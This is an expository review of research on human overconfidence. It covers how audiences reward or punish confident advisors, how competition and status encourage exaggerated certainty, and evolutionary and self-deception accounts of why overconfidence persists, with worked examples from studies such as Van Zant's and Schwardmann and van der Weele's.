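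In their first experiment, 444 online participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces and then chose a partner for a round with a cash prize, in which the partner's score would count as much as their own. Half read statements from two candidates. One said he had done better in a practice round than the vast majority of people, while the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half instead watched videos in which the candidates gave details such as where they came from. One candidate spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a confident voice, while the other was hunched and quiet. Participants chose a candidate, learned that both had scored below average, and chose again.

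| Version | Participants | Chose the confident candidate before / after results, confidence in words | Chose the confident candidate before / after results, confidence in manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, guessing emotions | 444 | 68% / 40% | 69% / 67% |
| Men, guessing ages | 201 | 59% / 36% | 69% / 66% |
| Women, guessing emotions | 311 | 69% / 38% | 71% / 66% |
| Men, manner shown in person | 256 | 60% / 37% | 66% / 65% |

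In all four versions, candidates who had claimed to do well lost their lead after the results came out, while those who had only acted confident kept it. In the version with live meetings, the results were average rather than poor, so a candidate could lose the job without having made a wildly wrong claim.

The reversal came both from punishing the confident candidate and from sparing the cautious one. In the first version, the confident candidate's desirability as a partner, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell by 1.59 points after a confident claim and by 1.30 after a confident manner. The cautious candidate's rating did not change when he had correctly predicted a low score, but fell by 0.62 points when he had only looked timid. His ratings therefore accounted for about two thirds of the difference between words and manner. The cautious candidate's ratings accounted for nearly all of that difference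 in the version with women, while in the live version the confident candidate's steeper fall mattered more. An advisor who admits in advance that she may be wrong seems to gain some protection if she is.

The words and body language in these experiments also differed in content, because the statements concerned the task and the videos didn't. Nobody can show that someone who sits confidently while talking about his home town has overrated his skill at reading faces. In one of two further experiments that bear on this, with 462 participants, both candidates responded to their poor scores by claiming that they had never been confident in their ability. Participants rated the confident candidate's denial, together with his general trustworthiness, at 3.63 out of 6 if he had only acted confident but at 2.33 if he had said that he did well.

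In another experiment, all participants watched the same two men silently use a tablet computer. One nodded and tapped fluently for 20 seconds, while the other hesitated. Some participants believed that the men were taking the emotion test, and others believed that they were rating products online. According to Tenney and colleagues, a confident manner became a disadvantage only when it was clearly tied to a claim that the results could disprove. This suggests that an advisor is exposed as overconfident when her confidence is linked to something that can be checked, and that words usually make this link clearer than posture does.

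### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An advisor can avoid being confidently wrong by admitting uncertainty, but people react worse to some ways of doing so than to others. In 2018, Gaertig and Simmons found that people rated advisors lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured whether people followed the advice, rather than what they thought of the advisor.

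They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money by predicting sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's preferences. Participants made their own prediction and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human advisor. Some saw only the guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, while in two they could move their prediction part of the way toward the advisor's.

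In the ten studies on sport, people were about three percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's prediction if it came with an interval. The effect was positive in nine of the ten studies and statistically significant in five of those. The effect is too small to matter much to a single advisor, but it contradicts the common belief that audiences punish any sign of uncertainty.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why an interval might help. People who know that sport is unpredictable may not believe an advisor who claims to know the exact score. An interval also lets people check their own guesses, since someone who predicted 70 points can see that 70 is well outside the range. Neither reason applies to "I'm not sure", which describes the advisor's state of mind but not which totals are likely.

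The distinction also makes sense if confidence is a commitment. An advisor who gives 75% intervals commits herself to being right about three times in four, which clients can check over a season. If she says only that she is unsure, she commits herself to almost nothing, so she can hardly be proved wrong, but clients have little reason to follow her. A wide interval is also more likely than a single number to be right about any one game. If the teams score 52, the guess of 45 was wrong but the interval was right.

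But audiences seem to respond to the presence of an interval more than to its quality. The interval's effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or random, whether people had seen how earlier predictions turned out, or whether the interval was set at 75% or 95%. An advisor could therefore benefit from an interval that is far too narrow until somebody counts how often the outcome falls outside it. The results may also apply better to models than to people, because only two of the 12 studies used human advisors.

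Some listeners think less of highly confident advisors even before any prediction fails. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (*Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*), Palmeira and Heath identified reflective thinkers with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. These people tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that the outcome was predictable.

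The exception suggests that reflective people may judge an advisor's confidence against how predictable the subject is, rather than simply being hostile to confidence. Someone who believes that nobody can forecast football with 95% accuracy can treat "95% sure" as evidence against the advisor before seeing any results. Feedback is therefore less important, but only for listeners who know enough about the subject to recognise an implausible figure. A patient who doesn't know how reliable a diagnosis usually is would still need the doctor's track record.

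### When does exaggeration pay?

Whether an advisor benefits from exaggerating her certainty depends on what she gains by it and how likely she is to suffer for it. Suppose that sounding certain earns her an extra £30 in fees for each piece of advice, that 30% of her advice is wrong, and that a client who discovers a confident error takes away business worth £200. If clients discover every error, exaggeration costs her an average of £60 per piece of advice, so she would do better to be honest. If they discover only a third of her errors, the average cost falls to £20 and she gains £10 per piece of advice.

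Feedback therefore has to reach the client, which is less likely when checking an advisor's record takes money or effort. Clients may then check too rarely to deter an overconfident advisor, and Sah and colleagues' participants checked confident advisors least. Giving clients the record for free would help more than warning them to be sceptical, since participants who lacked feedback already gave cautious ratings but still followed the confident advisor.

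An advisor's confidence attracts clients immediately, but they can discover that it was unwarranted only once they see results. In the experiments, participants saw results within a session and could change their minds before the paid round. A client who hires a pension advisor may wait decades, by which time the advisor has collected her fees and perhaps retired. Even an error that destroys her reputation would then do her little harm. None of the experiments described here tested such delays, so their effect on trust is inferred from what happens when there is no feedback.

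The claim must also be clear enough for a result to contradict it. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose predictions people can easily compare with events. They contrast these with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, full of conditions and slow to come true. If a consultant says that a merger "could transform the business", almost no outcome can prove her wrong, although clients may remember her as very sure.

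Modest exaggeration can be hard to detect even when an advisor's claims are clear. Sah and colleagues' confident and unconfident advisors differed by 65 points in confidence, and the inaccurate ones were wrong five times in a row. A calibrated advisor who was 95% confident each time would get five in a row wrong about once in three million tries. Price and Stone's extreme advisor added only about 15 points to the moderate one's figures. If an advisor says "85%" but is right 70% of the time, a client would need 40 or 50 results to have a good chance of telling her apart from a calibrated advisor with bad luck. At one forecast a month, that takes about four years.

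## Does competition for influence and status reward overconfidence?

An advisor who exaggerates her confidence only a little may keep her clients for years before they can tell from her record. In the meantime, she may take business from advisors who state their confidence honestly, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

Suppose two forecasters both think that a share has a 70% chance of rising, and a client will hire the one whose forecast is closer to the outcome. If both say "70%", they tie, and each has an even chance of getting the job. If one says "80%" instead, she wins whenever the share rises, which is 70% of the time. Her rival can then say "90%", and so on until both say "100%". They are tied again, but neither gains by backing down, because a forecaster who says "70%" against a rival's "100%" wins only when the share falls. The client gets two forecasts that are 30 points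 too confident. LeCompte, who summarises investment research, describes a similar result from a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, in which competing forecasters can rationally state extreme probabilities.

### A market for advice

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested whether competition has this effect on real advisors. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs, and could buy advice from other volunteers. According to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, each guesser bought advice from one of four advisors in each of eight rounds. Before buying, guessers could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had chosen. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely adds that advisors gave their guesses as percentages, so a confident advisor could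 put nearly everything on one range of weights while a cautious one spread the percentages over several.

More confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. In later rounds guessers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger, so overconfidence did not become a bad sales strategy. One reason may be that guessers who left an overconfident advisor had to choose among the other three, and could easily pick one who was just as overconfident.

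In a second study, each customer had only one advisor and simply decided whether to buy. Advisors were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but their answers no longer became more precise from round to round. Competition therefore seems to increase overconfidence, but it isn't the only cause. In a third study, competition had this effect even when advisors differed in quality. This is a harder test because good advisors can then compete on quality as well as confidence, and customers have more to gain from comparing records.

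Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on customers, who are "getting what they paid for" because they reward confidence and do not punish mistakes enough. But competition can also hurt customers who rely on confidence sensibly, because it gives poorly informed advisors a reason to sound as sure as well-informed ones.

### Do advisors believe what they say?

The advisors in this market may have believed their own figures, or they may have inflated them to make a sale. Overconfidence is sincere when an advisor's private confidence exceeds her accuracy. Exaggeration is strategic when she deliberately states more confidence than she privately has. The two add up:

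stated confidence − accuracy = (private confidence − accuracy) + (stated confidence − private confidence)

Sales records and stated percentages show only an advisor's total overconfidence. Gaertig and Simmons think it has two sources, since advisors presumably share the general tendency to be too sure of their estimates, but may also exaggerate knowingly because they believe it benefits them. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how confident people are in private.

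Van Zant (2021) made this comparison in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*. In his first experiment, 216 online participants predicted whether each of ten stocks would end up above or below a reference price, and stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Half were private decision-makers whose answers nobody else would see. The other half were advisors, who believed a partner saw their confidence in each round and then decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each sale earned the advisor a ticket in a $50 raffle.

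The partner was in fact an algorithm based on the choices of 101 earlier participants, and Van Zant made sure it penalised overconfidence overall. In the first round, the odds of being hired were more than four times as high for an advisor who said "90%" as for one who said "60%". After that, confidence mattered only when a prediction proved wrong. An advisor's odds of being hired next time were about a fifth as high after a wrong prediction at "90%" as after one at "60%".

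Participants were on average 81% confident but 53% accurate. Advisors were more overconfident than private decision-makers, and remained so in the tenth round. Their overconfidence did not help them, since an advisor with average confidence would have been about 11% more likely to be hired if her confidence had been about 14 points lower. After a mistake, private decision-makers became slightly less overconfident and advisors did not, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

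Having an audience added much less overconfidence than people already had in private. Van Zant's averages imply that advisors stated about three percentage points more confidence than private decision-makers, who were already more than 20 points too confident. Without that exaggeration, clients would still have received badly overconfident advice.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that advisors can learn from being punished. They had only ten rounds, and the partner's decisions varied enough to obscure the link between overconfidence and losing business. That link was strong for just 16 advisors, too few to tell whether they adjusted. Van Zant suggests that people may exaggerate out of habit, after a lifetime of dealing with audiences who reward it. On that view, advisors exaggerate strategically, to look competent, but don't check whether the strategy is working.

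### What makes advisors exaggerate?

Van Zant's next two experiments measured both kinds of confidence in the same people. Participants first advised somebody else and then judged the same stocks privately, with a scoring rule that paid them to report their confidence honestly. In one experiment, 362 people completed a sentence stating either the chance that they could "accurately tell" the client where the price would be or the chance that the price would be above or below the reference. Only people given the first wording expressed more confidence as advisors than in private. Both wordings express the same probability, but the first draws attention to the advisor's ability.

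Money also affected how much confidence advisors stated. In the other experiment, all 220 participants used the sentence about their own ability, but only some could earn more by being hired. Those who could stated more confidence publicly than privately, while the rest stated slightly less publicly than privately. This counts against the explanation that advisors exaggerate to give clients a more useful answer, because a firm answer would have been just as useful to clients when the advisor earned nothing from it.

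Van Zant also concludes that the advisors had not deceived themselves, because their confidence fell once their answers were private and they earned more by being honest. Neither the wording nor the hiring payment had a significant effect on private confidence. The test is convincing for exaggeration that lasts a few minutes, but it cannot show whether an advisor who has sounded certain in front of clients for 20 years has come to believe herself. If she has, comparing her public and private confidence would count all of her overconfidence as sincere.

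A fourth experiment had less clear results. In it, 360 people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the weights of people in photographs, but the ranges contained the right weight only 61% of the time. When participants could earn money by seeming expert, they gave narrower ranges in public than in private. But the difference was small, and the payment may have narrowed their private ranges a little too. Half the participants gave their public ranges first, so some may have repeated them in private.

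Outside the laboratory, Van Zant asked professional advisors in fields such as finance, law and consulting to recall two occasions at work, one when their pay, job or client depended on seeming expert and one when nothing depended on it. Of the 94 advisors whose answers he analysed, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified when something was at stake, compared with 16% when nothing was. Asking people directly can reveal deliberate exaggeration, which is rarely clear from behaviour alone, but the answers depend on memory and on people's willingness to admit it.

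The results suggest that clients should get a more honest figure by asking "How likely is the price to rise?" than "How confident are you that you're right?", because the second question sounds like a test of the advisor. Van Zant also recommends advisors who earn a salary, or a bonus for satisfied clients, over those paid mainly for recruiting new clients. Neither measure would do much about advisors who are sincerely overconfident.

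### Being chosen and being ignored

An advisor's best strategy may also depend on whether the client already listens to her. If he listens to a rival instead, she has little to lose by being wrong, and a bold forecast that comes true could win him over. Once he listens to her, a bold mistake could drive him away. A model by Bayarri and DeGroot predicts that advisors who want influence will exaggerate their confidence when they are ignored and understate it once they are chosen. Social rank theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people who feel low in a group become submissive and cautious.

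Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, using a game in which a client looks for a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client first chooses which of two advisors to follow. Both advisors then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second, and the share of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each advisor names an urn and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The client opens the urn that the chosen advisor named, and everyone sees whether it contains the coin. About 120 participants each played one advisor, while a computer played the other advisor and the client.

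Advisors were generally overconfident, and more so when the client had ignored them. This shift was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.28), but it fits the competitive strategy better than the submissive one. About a third of the participants instead became more confident when chosen, so neither strategy describes everyone.

Advisors also seemed to consider whether they deserved to be chosen. Hertz and colleagues gave each piece of advice a score equal to its confidence level, positive if the advice was right and negative if it was wrong. If two advisors say "black" at levels 4 and 2, they score 4 and 2 when the coin is in the black urn, and −4 and −2 when it is in the white urn. A running comparison of their scores shows who has given better advice recently. Participants were most overconfident when they were ahead on this measure but the client still preferred the rival. The same pattern appeared when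 people played all three roles. *Blend in or stand out*, which relates people's strategies in a similar game to their social anxiety, also replicated earlier results.

Hertz and colleagues report the pattern in every group, although only the online participants earned a bonus for being chosen. Those in the laboratory and the brain scanner received a fixed payment. Van Zant's advisors, by contrast, stopped exaggerating when they earned nothing by being hired. Repeatedly and visibly losing a client to a less accurate rival may be enough to make people compete without pay.

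Unlike Van Zant's experiments, this game cannot separate the two parts of overconfidence, because it compares stated confidence with the evidence on the screen and does not record private judgements. People who saw the grid for half a second may honestly have misjudged it. That could explain their general overconfidence, but it less naturally explains why their stated confidence changed with the client's choice.

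### Status in groups

People working in groups compete for influence even when they aren't selling anything. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, found that people who overrated their rank gained higher status, meaning respect and influence among the other members. This held across several studies, some of short meetings and others of groups that worked together for longer. One study manipulated confidence experimentally, which makes it less likely that some other trait, such as sociability, explains the result.

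To find out how overconfidence produces status, researchers compared the behaviours that overconfident people showed with those that observers took as signs of competence. The two sets overlapped. Overconfident people spoke more, used a confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calm and relaxed. This behaviour can mislead because it often does accompany ability. Group members can conclude that a person who keeps offering answers must know the subject, even if that person never boasts.

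Anderson and colleagues also found that people who wanted status, or whom the experimenters had led to want it, became more overconfident. Van Zant cites this as evidence that wanting to look competent can produce genuine overconfidence in private judgement, although he found no sign of it in his own advisors. Anderson and colleagues asked people how they ranked against others, a question vague enough to allow a flattering answer, while Van Zant asked for the probability of being right about a stock and paid for honesty. People may find it easier to believe that they are better than their colleagues than to believe a specific, inflated probability.

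People may keep status gained in this way even after others learn their real ability. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, showed group members how well each person had actually performed. In three studies, members did not react negatively to those exposed as overconfident, and still viewed them positively. Even if an overconfident member does fall in the group's opinion, she can still have gained overall if she ends up no lower than an equally able colleague who was modest from the start.

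Groups judge their members largely by manner, and Tenney and colleagues later found that a confident manner harms people's standing less than confident claims do. This may explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which audiences turned against confident witnesses and advisors.

### How overconfidence spreads

If overconfident people gain clients and status, others may imitate them. People may also become more confident simply by spending time with confident people. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested this in six studies of overplacement, the tendency to overrate one's rank relative to others. When they randomly assigned people to work in pairs, partners came to resemble each other in how far they overrated their rank. The resemblance can't be due to confident people choosing confident partners, because the pairs were random.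 In a controlled experiment, people who observed overconfident peers became more overconfident themselves.

The effect lasted for days and carried over to different tasks. One person's overconfidence could also spread through intermediaries to someone that person had never met. Participants did not report being aware of the influence. They picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group, which would help explain why some firms and professions are more overconfident than others.

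Meeting a confident colleague could instead have made people less sure of themselves, since other research finds that people often respond to a dominant person by becoming more deferential. In Paese and Kinnaly's experiment, participants became more overconfident after seeing an overconfident speaker's answers, but they also copied many of those answers, so their higher confidence may have reflected trust in the speaker rather than in themselves. Asking people to rank their own performance avoids much of this ambiguity.

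Cheng and colleagues did not try to establish why overconfidence spreads. People might conform to what seems normal, copy those who look successful, or fear disapproval if they seem less sure than everyone else. Only the second explanation depends on overconfidence being rewarded. The theory also implies that modest groups make their members more modest, though Cheng and colleagues concentrated on overconfidence.

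Sincere and strategic overconfidence are harder to separate when overconfidence spreads from one advisor to another. If an advisor knowingly exaggerates her confidence because a rival is taking her clients, the trainee who sits beside her may come to believe that this much confidence is normal and warranted. His public and private confidence figures would then match, even though he learned his overconfidence from her deliberate exaggeration.

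### Famous forecasters

Evidence from real markets for opinion supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, a blog post, describes an analysis of how many followers forecasters gained over time. Accurate predictions increased the number slightly, while confidence had nearly three times as much effect. Following someone requires no commitment, and people may do it because bold predictions are entertaining, so the result doesn't show how many followers would have acted on the advice.

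The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Experts the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate and more overconfident. Tetlock connected this with the experts' style of thinking. Those who explained events through one big idea told simple, decisive stories that suited broadcasts, but they forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas and kept qualifying their conclusions.

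The comparison cannot show that overconfidence made these experts famous. Producers may have chosen them for their vivid stories, and the thinking style behind those stories may also have made them overconfident. Fame may also have increased their confidence, since people who are constantly asked for their opinion have some reason to think it valuable. And the media are a particular kind of client, because they need interesting guests right away and lose little if a forecast proves wrong years later.

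Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so they had little to gain from exaggerating to him. Their overconfidence was therefore probably mostly sincere, even if they exaggerated on television.

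## Could overconfidence have evolved because it pays?

Tetlock's experts seem to have believed their own forecasts, and sincere overconfidence is harder to explain than deliberate exaggeration. An advisor who knowingly exaggerates to win clients can still be sensible with her own money, but one who believes her exaggerated figures will make bad decisions for herself too. Some researchers argue that natural selection favoured overconfidence even though it leads to such mistakes, because its benefits outweighed the harm they caused.

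There are two main accounts of these benefits. According to the first, overconfident people compete for food, territory or jobs that more realistic people leave to others, and they win often enough to benefit overall. This benefit doesn't require anyone to notice their confidence, because it depends only on what that confidence leads them to do. According to the second, overconfident people persuade others more easily because they believe what they say.

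### Winning contested resources

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler developed the first account in a mathematical model published in *Nature* in 2011. Two rivals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each rival claims the resource only if she believes she is stronger, but she can be wrong.

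| | Rival claims | Rival does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | *r* − *c* if stronger, −*c* if weaker | *r* |
| Do not claim | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that a person is stronger than her rival, claiming against a rival who also claims brings her an average of

*p*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *pr* − *c*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/*r*. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, so *p* is 0.5, and a conflict costs each of them 1. Claiming the resource then gains 0.5 on average if it is worth 3, but loses 0.25 if it is worth 1.5.

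Overconfidence can help because "claim if you think you're stronger" is often the wrong rule. When the resource is worth 3, a person needs only a one in three chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile. Someone with a 40% chance would gain 0.2 on average by fighting, but if she judges her chances accurately, she will stay out because she is probably weaker. Overconfidence corrects this by making her think she is stronger. When the resource is worth 1.5, she needs a two in three chance, so the same rule makes her too bold. She would then do better to be underconfident against a rival who is sure to claim.

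But rivals sometimes back down, which makes claiming more attractive. Suppose people have no useful information about who is stronger, so unbiased people think they are stronger, and claim, half of the time. Claiming a resource worth 1.5 against an unbiased rival loses 0.25 on average if the rival also claims and gains 1.5 if the rival doesn't, for an average gain of 0.625. An overconfident person who always claims will therefore do better than unbiased people. As overconfidence spreads, fewer rivals back down and the advantage shrinks. It disappears when the share of people who claim reaches *r* ÷ (*r*/2 + *c*), which is about 86% in this example. If the resource is worth 3, claiming is better than backing down even when everyone else claims.

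In this simplified version, unbiased beliefs are stable only if the resource is worth exactly two thirds of the cost of a conflict. Selection favours overconfidence if the resource is worth more than that and underconfidence if it is worth less. In Johnson and Fowler's full model, people have some information about their rivals, but the conclusion is similar. Populations tend to become overconfident if contested resources are valuable enough relative to the cost of competing for them, and unbiased beliefs are stable only under limited conditions.

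This result depends on people misjudging who is stronger. If everyone could see exactly who was stronger, an unbiased rival would back down only when she was weaker. A weaker person who claimed anyway would therefore always face a rival who also claimed, and would be harmed in the conflict and win nothing.

The model concerns overplacement, since it depends on how people rank themselves against a rival. This doesn't fit easily with Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves too low on hard tasks. An evolved tendency towards overplacement could exist alongside the effect of difficulty, but the model doesn't explain why hard tasks sometimes reverse that tendency.

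### Would accurate beliefs do just as well?

The main objection to the model is that bold behaviour doesn't require a false belief. The person with a 40% chance of winning a resource worth 3 gains 0.2 on average by claiming it. She will claim it if she knows her chances and claims whenever they exceed one in three. She will also claim it if she wrongly thinks her chances are 60% and claims whenever she believes she is stronger. If the resource is worth only 2, however, she needs a 50% chance to break even. With accurate beliefs she stays out, but if she is overconfident she still claims and loses 0.2 on average. Accurate beliefs therefore do as well as overconfidence when the stakes are fixed and better when they vary.

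Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this point in 2010 about a wider group of theories, which hold that people evolved to err in whichever direction is less harmful to them. James Marshall and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2013 to evolutionary explanations of overconfidence. If they are right, Johnson and Fowler's model explains why people might compete boldly, but not why they would overrate themselves. Overconfidence does well in the model partly because people have to follow a fixed rule, under which only a biased belief can make them bolder.

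Johnson, Daniel Blumstein, Fowler and Martie Haselton replied in the same year that calculating probabilities and weighing them against consequences takes time and mental effort, and that natural selection can only modify existing brains. A biased belief may be an easier way to produce good decisions than accurate beliefs combined with a different rule for every situation. An animal that mistakes some sticks for snakes will survive well enough without estimating the probability of a snake each time.

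This reply shows that false beliefs could have evolved, but whether they did depends on how hard it is for people to adjust their behaviour without them. People can at least sometimes do so, as when homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their house will probably burn down, because they understand that an unlikely event can be worth preparing for. Defenders of the model need to explain why people could not treat a contest the same way.

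The objection is weaker if other people respond to the belief itself. In that case, a person with accurate beliefs can copy an overconfident person's decisions but may not be able to copy that person's effect on an audience. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2007 model by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that supports this point. The model gives no reason to expect evolution to produce well-calibrated beliefs once people's beliefs can influence how others see them.

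### Believing one's own exaggeration

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Someone who knows she is lying may give herself away, for example by hesitating before she answers. If she believes what she says, she has no conscious lie to reveal. She also avoids the mental effort of keeping track of the truth while telling others something different. And if her claim proves false, people may punish her less because she seems to have made an honest mistake.

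Von Hippel and Trivers's theory is about deception in general, but it also applies to overconfidence. Suppose an advisor is competing for a contract worth £1,000, which she will win by exaggerating her ability unless the client realises the exaggeration is deliberate. If clients notice one bluff in five, bluffing earns £800 on average. An advisor who sincerely overrates herself earns the full £1,000, but she also makes mistakes elsewhere by acting on her false belief. Self-deception is better than bluffing if those mistakes cost her less than £200. If clients notice only one bluff in 20, the mistakes must cost less than £50 for self-deception to be better.

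The theory therefore holds only if people are reasonably good at spotting lies. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports that people in laboratory studies generally do only slightly better than chance. It adds that these studies may understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life, where the liar may be facing a spouse, a professional recruiter or a loan officer. If people really are poor at spotting lies, though, a bluffer would usually succeed while still knowing the truth.

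In *Protesting too much*, a commentary published alongside von Hippel and Trivers's paper, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) objected that the theory ignores the moral cost of deceiving people and whether listeners will believe self-deceivers. If people feel bad about lying, they may deceive themselves to avoid guilt, even when nobody could catch them. And listeners who know that self-deception is common have less reason to trust a speaker just because she is sincere. McKay and colleagues proposed that people sometimes make flattering claims to send a signal to themselves, which could explain why self-deceivers often don't fully believe what they say. This partial belief is a difficulty for a theory that relies on sincere belief to hide the signs of lying.

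Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, questioned whether self-deception is needed at all, asking why creatures that were merely machines for survival and reproduction would misinform themselves. Selection might instead have made people better at controlling their faces and voices when they lie. As in the objection to Johnson and Fowler's model, the useful behaviour could in principle evolve without the false belief. Von Hippel and Trivers can answer that controlling every sign of a lie takes effort, but it is an open question whether this effort is a greater disadvantage than being wrong.

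Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argued that calling the process "self-deception" creates logical difficulties. Someone who has come to believe her own exaggeration is mistaken when she repeats it, but she isn't lying. It is also unclear whether she must still know the truth at some level, as the word "deception" suggests. Von Hippel and Trivers listed this question among ten from commentators in their reply, *Reflections on self-deception* (2011). Later experiments mostly avoid the issue because they only test whether people's private beliefs become more flattering when they can gain by persuading others.

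### Do overconfident people fool others?

One test of the theory is whether people who overrate themselves are also overrated by others. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found this pattern among students judging academic ability. Observers overrated the overconfident students and underrated the underconfident ones. Lamba and Nityananda concluded that people may reward self-deception over accomplishment.

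But these measures can produce the same pattern when nobody has deceived anyone. Suppose that every student expects a grade of 60 and expects everyone else to get 60 too. If a student then gets 50, she and her classmates have all overrated her by 10 points. If she gets 70, they have all underrated her by 10 points. Her self-rating and her classmates' ratings are wrong in the same direction because both are compared with the same grade. To show that confidence influenced the classmates, researchers need to compare students of equal ability or change students' confidence experimentally.

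Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, tested lying ability more directly by having members of a group try to deceive one another. The better liars were not more self-deceptive, though they tended to be better at detecting other people's lies. However, the study measured self-deception as a personality trait, so von Hippel and Trivers could still be right that believing a particular claim makes it more convincing, even if people who generally deceive themselves are no better at knowingly telling lies.

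### Preparing to persuade an employer

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both steps of the theory, whether the prospect of persuading someone makes people overconfident and whether confidence makes them more persuasive. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich, divided into anonymous groups of four, took a 15-question intelligence test. Half of them learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be among the top two in their group, and answering honestly improved their chance of winning a €3 prize.

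People who expected to persuade an employer gave themselves a 62.0% chance of being in the top two on average, compared with 57.8% for the others. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so the average should have been 50%. The prospect of persuasion raised overconfidence from 7.8 to 12 percentage points. The difference was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant without one participant in the comparison group who put the chance at 5%. But a follow-up experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

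These figures are better evidence of self-deception than the advisors' public statements in Van Zant's experiments, because participants gave them privately and had a reason to be honest. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether people had become overconfident to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward to success or to appear consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for any of these motives, and some suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive.

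For the second step, the researchers changed people's confidence at random. Each contestant saw a ball that the computer drew from one of two urns. For those in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and for the rest, 15 were red. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time, so people who had done equally well could end up with different levels of confidence. Contestants then met four employers one at a time and told each of them only how likely they were to be in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study each contestant's face and body language before judging how likely the claim was to be true.

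In the sessions where employers had no training in spotting lies, each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.57. The effect was still 0.29 points after controlling for the figure contestants stated aloud. This suggests that some of the advantage came from their manner, as von Hippel and Trivers's theory predicts. But the self-deception in the first step was modest. Expecting to persuade someone raised people's private confidence by 4.2 points, which at that rate would have raised employers' estimates by only about 1.3 points.

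The experiment could have provided a stronger test of whether confidence works by hiding the signs of a lie. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting liars, which should have made bluffing less effective and sincere confidence more valuable. But these employers did not seem to respond to private confidence at all. Schwardmann and van der Weele caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result because, by chance, few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate the effects of confidence from those of ability.

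### Writing a persuasive essay

Soldà and colleagues examined how people might become overconfident when they want to persuade others. In their online experiment, 600 Americans answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then earned money for accurately estimating their score and rank. The other half earned money for writing an essay that convinced reviewers the writer had done well. Each group then did the other task, which they had not known about beforehand. A smaller laboratory version used 100 students in Brisbane. The table gives average results from the working paper.

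| | Online, estimate first | Online, essay first | Laboratory, estimate first | Laboratory, essay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 23.9 | 23.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| Participant's estimate | 22.5 | 23.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Estimate minus score | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 | +1.3 |
| Reviewers' guess | 21.8 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 23.1 |

People who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates of their own scores in both versions. But online, both groups underestimated their scores, so wanting to persuade others made people's estimates more accurate on average. It made them more overconfident only about their rank, which they overestimated by 23 percentage points, compared with 19 for the other group. In the laboratory, those who wrote the essay first overestimated their scores. Part of the gap between the groups arose because these students had scored about one question lower, though that difference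 in scores could easily be due to chance.

Some participants could also choose ten of their answers to check. Online, 80% of the answers checked by those about to write the essay were correct, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. The essay writers' sample was representative, because their success rate on the whole test was also almost exactly 80%. The difference arose because people who wanted an accurate estimate checked answers that were more likely to be wrong, presumably because they were unsure about them. The laboratory results are better evidence that people look for flattering information, because the students who were about to write the essay there chose questions on which they did 12 percentage points better than on the test as a whole.

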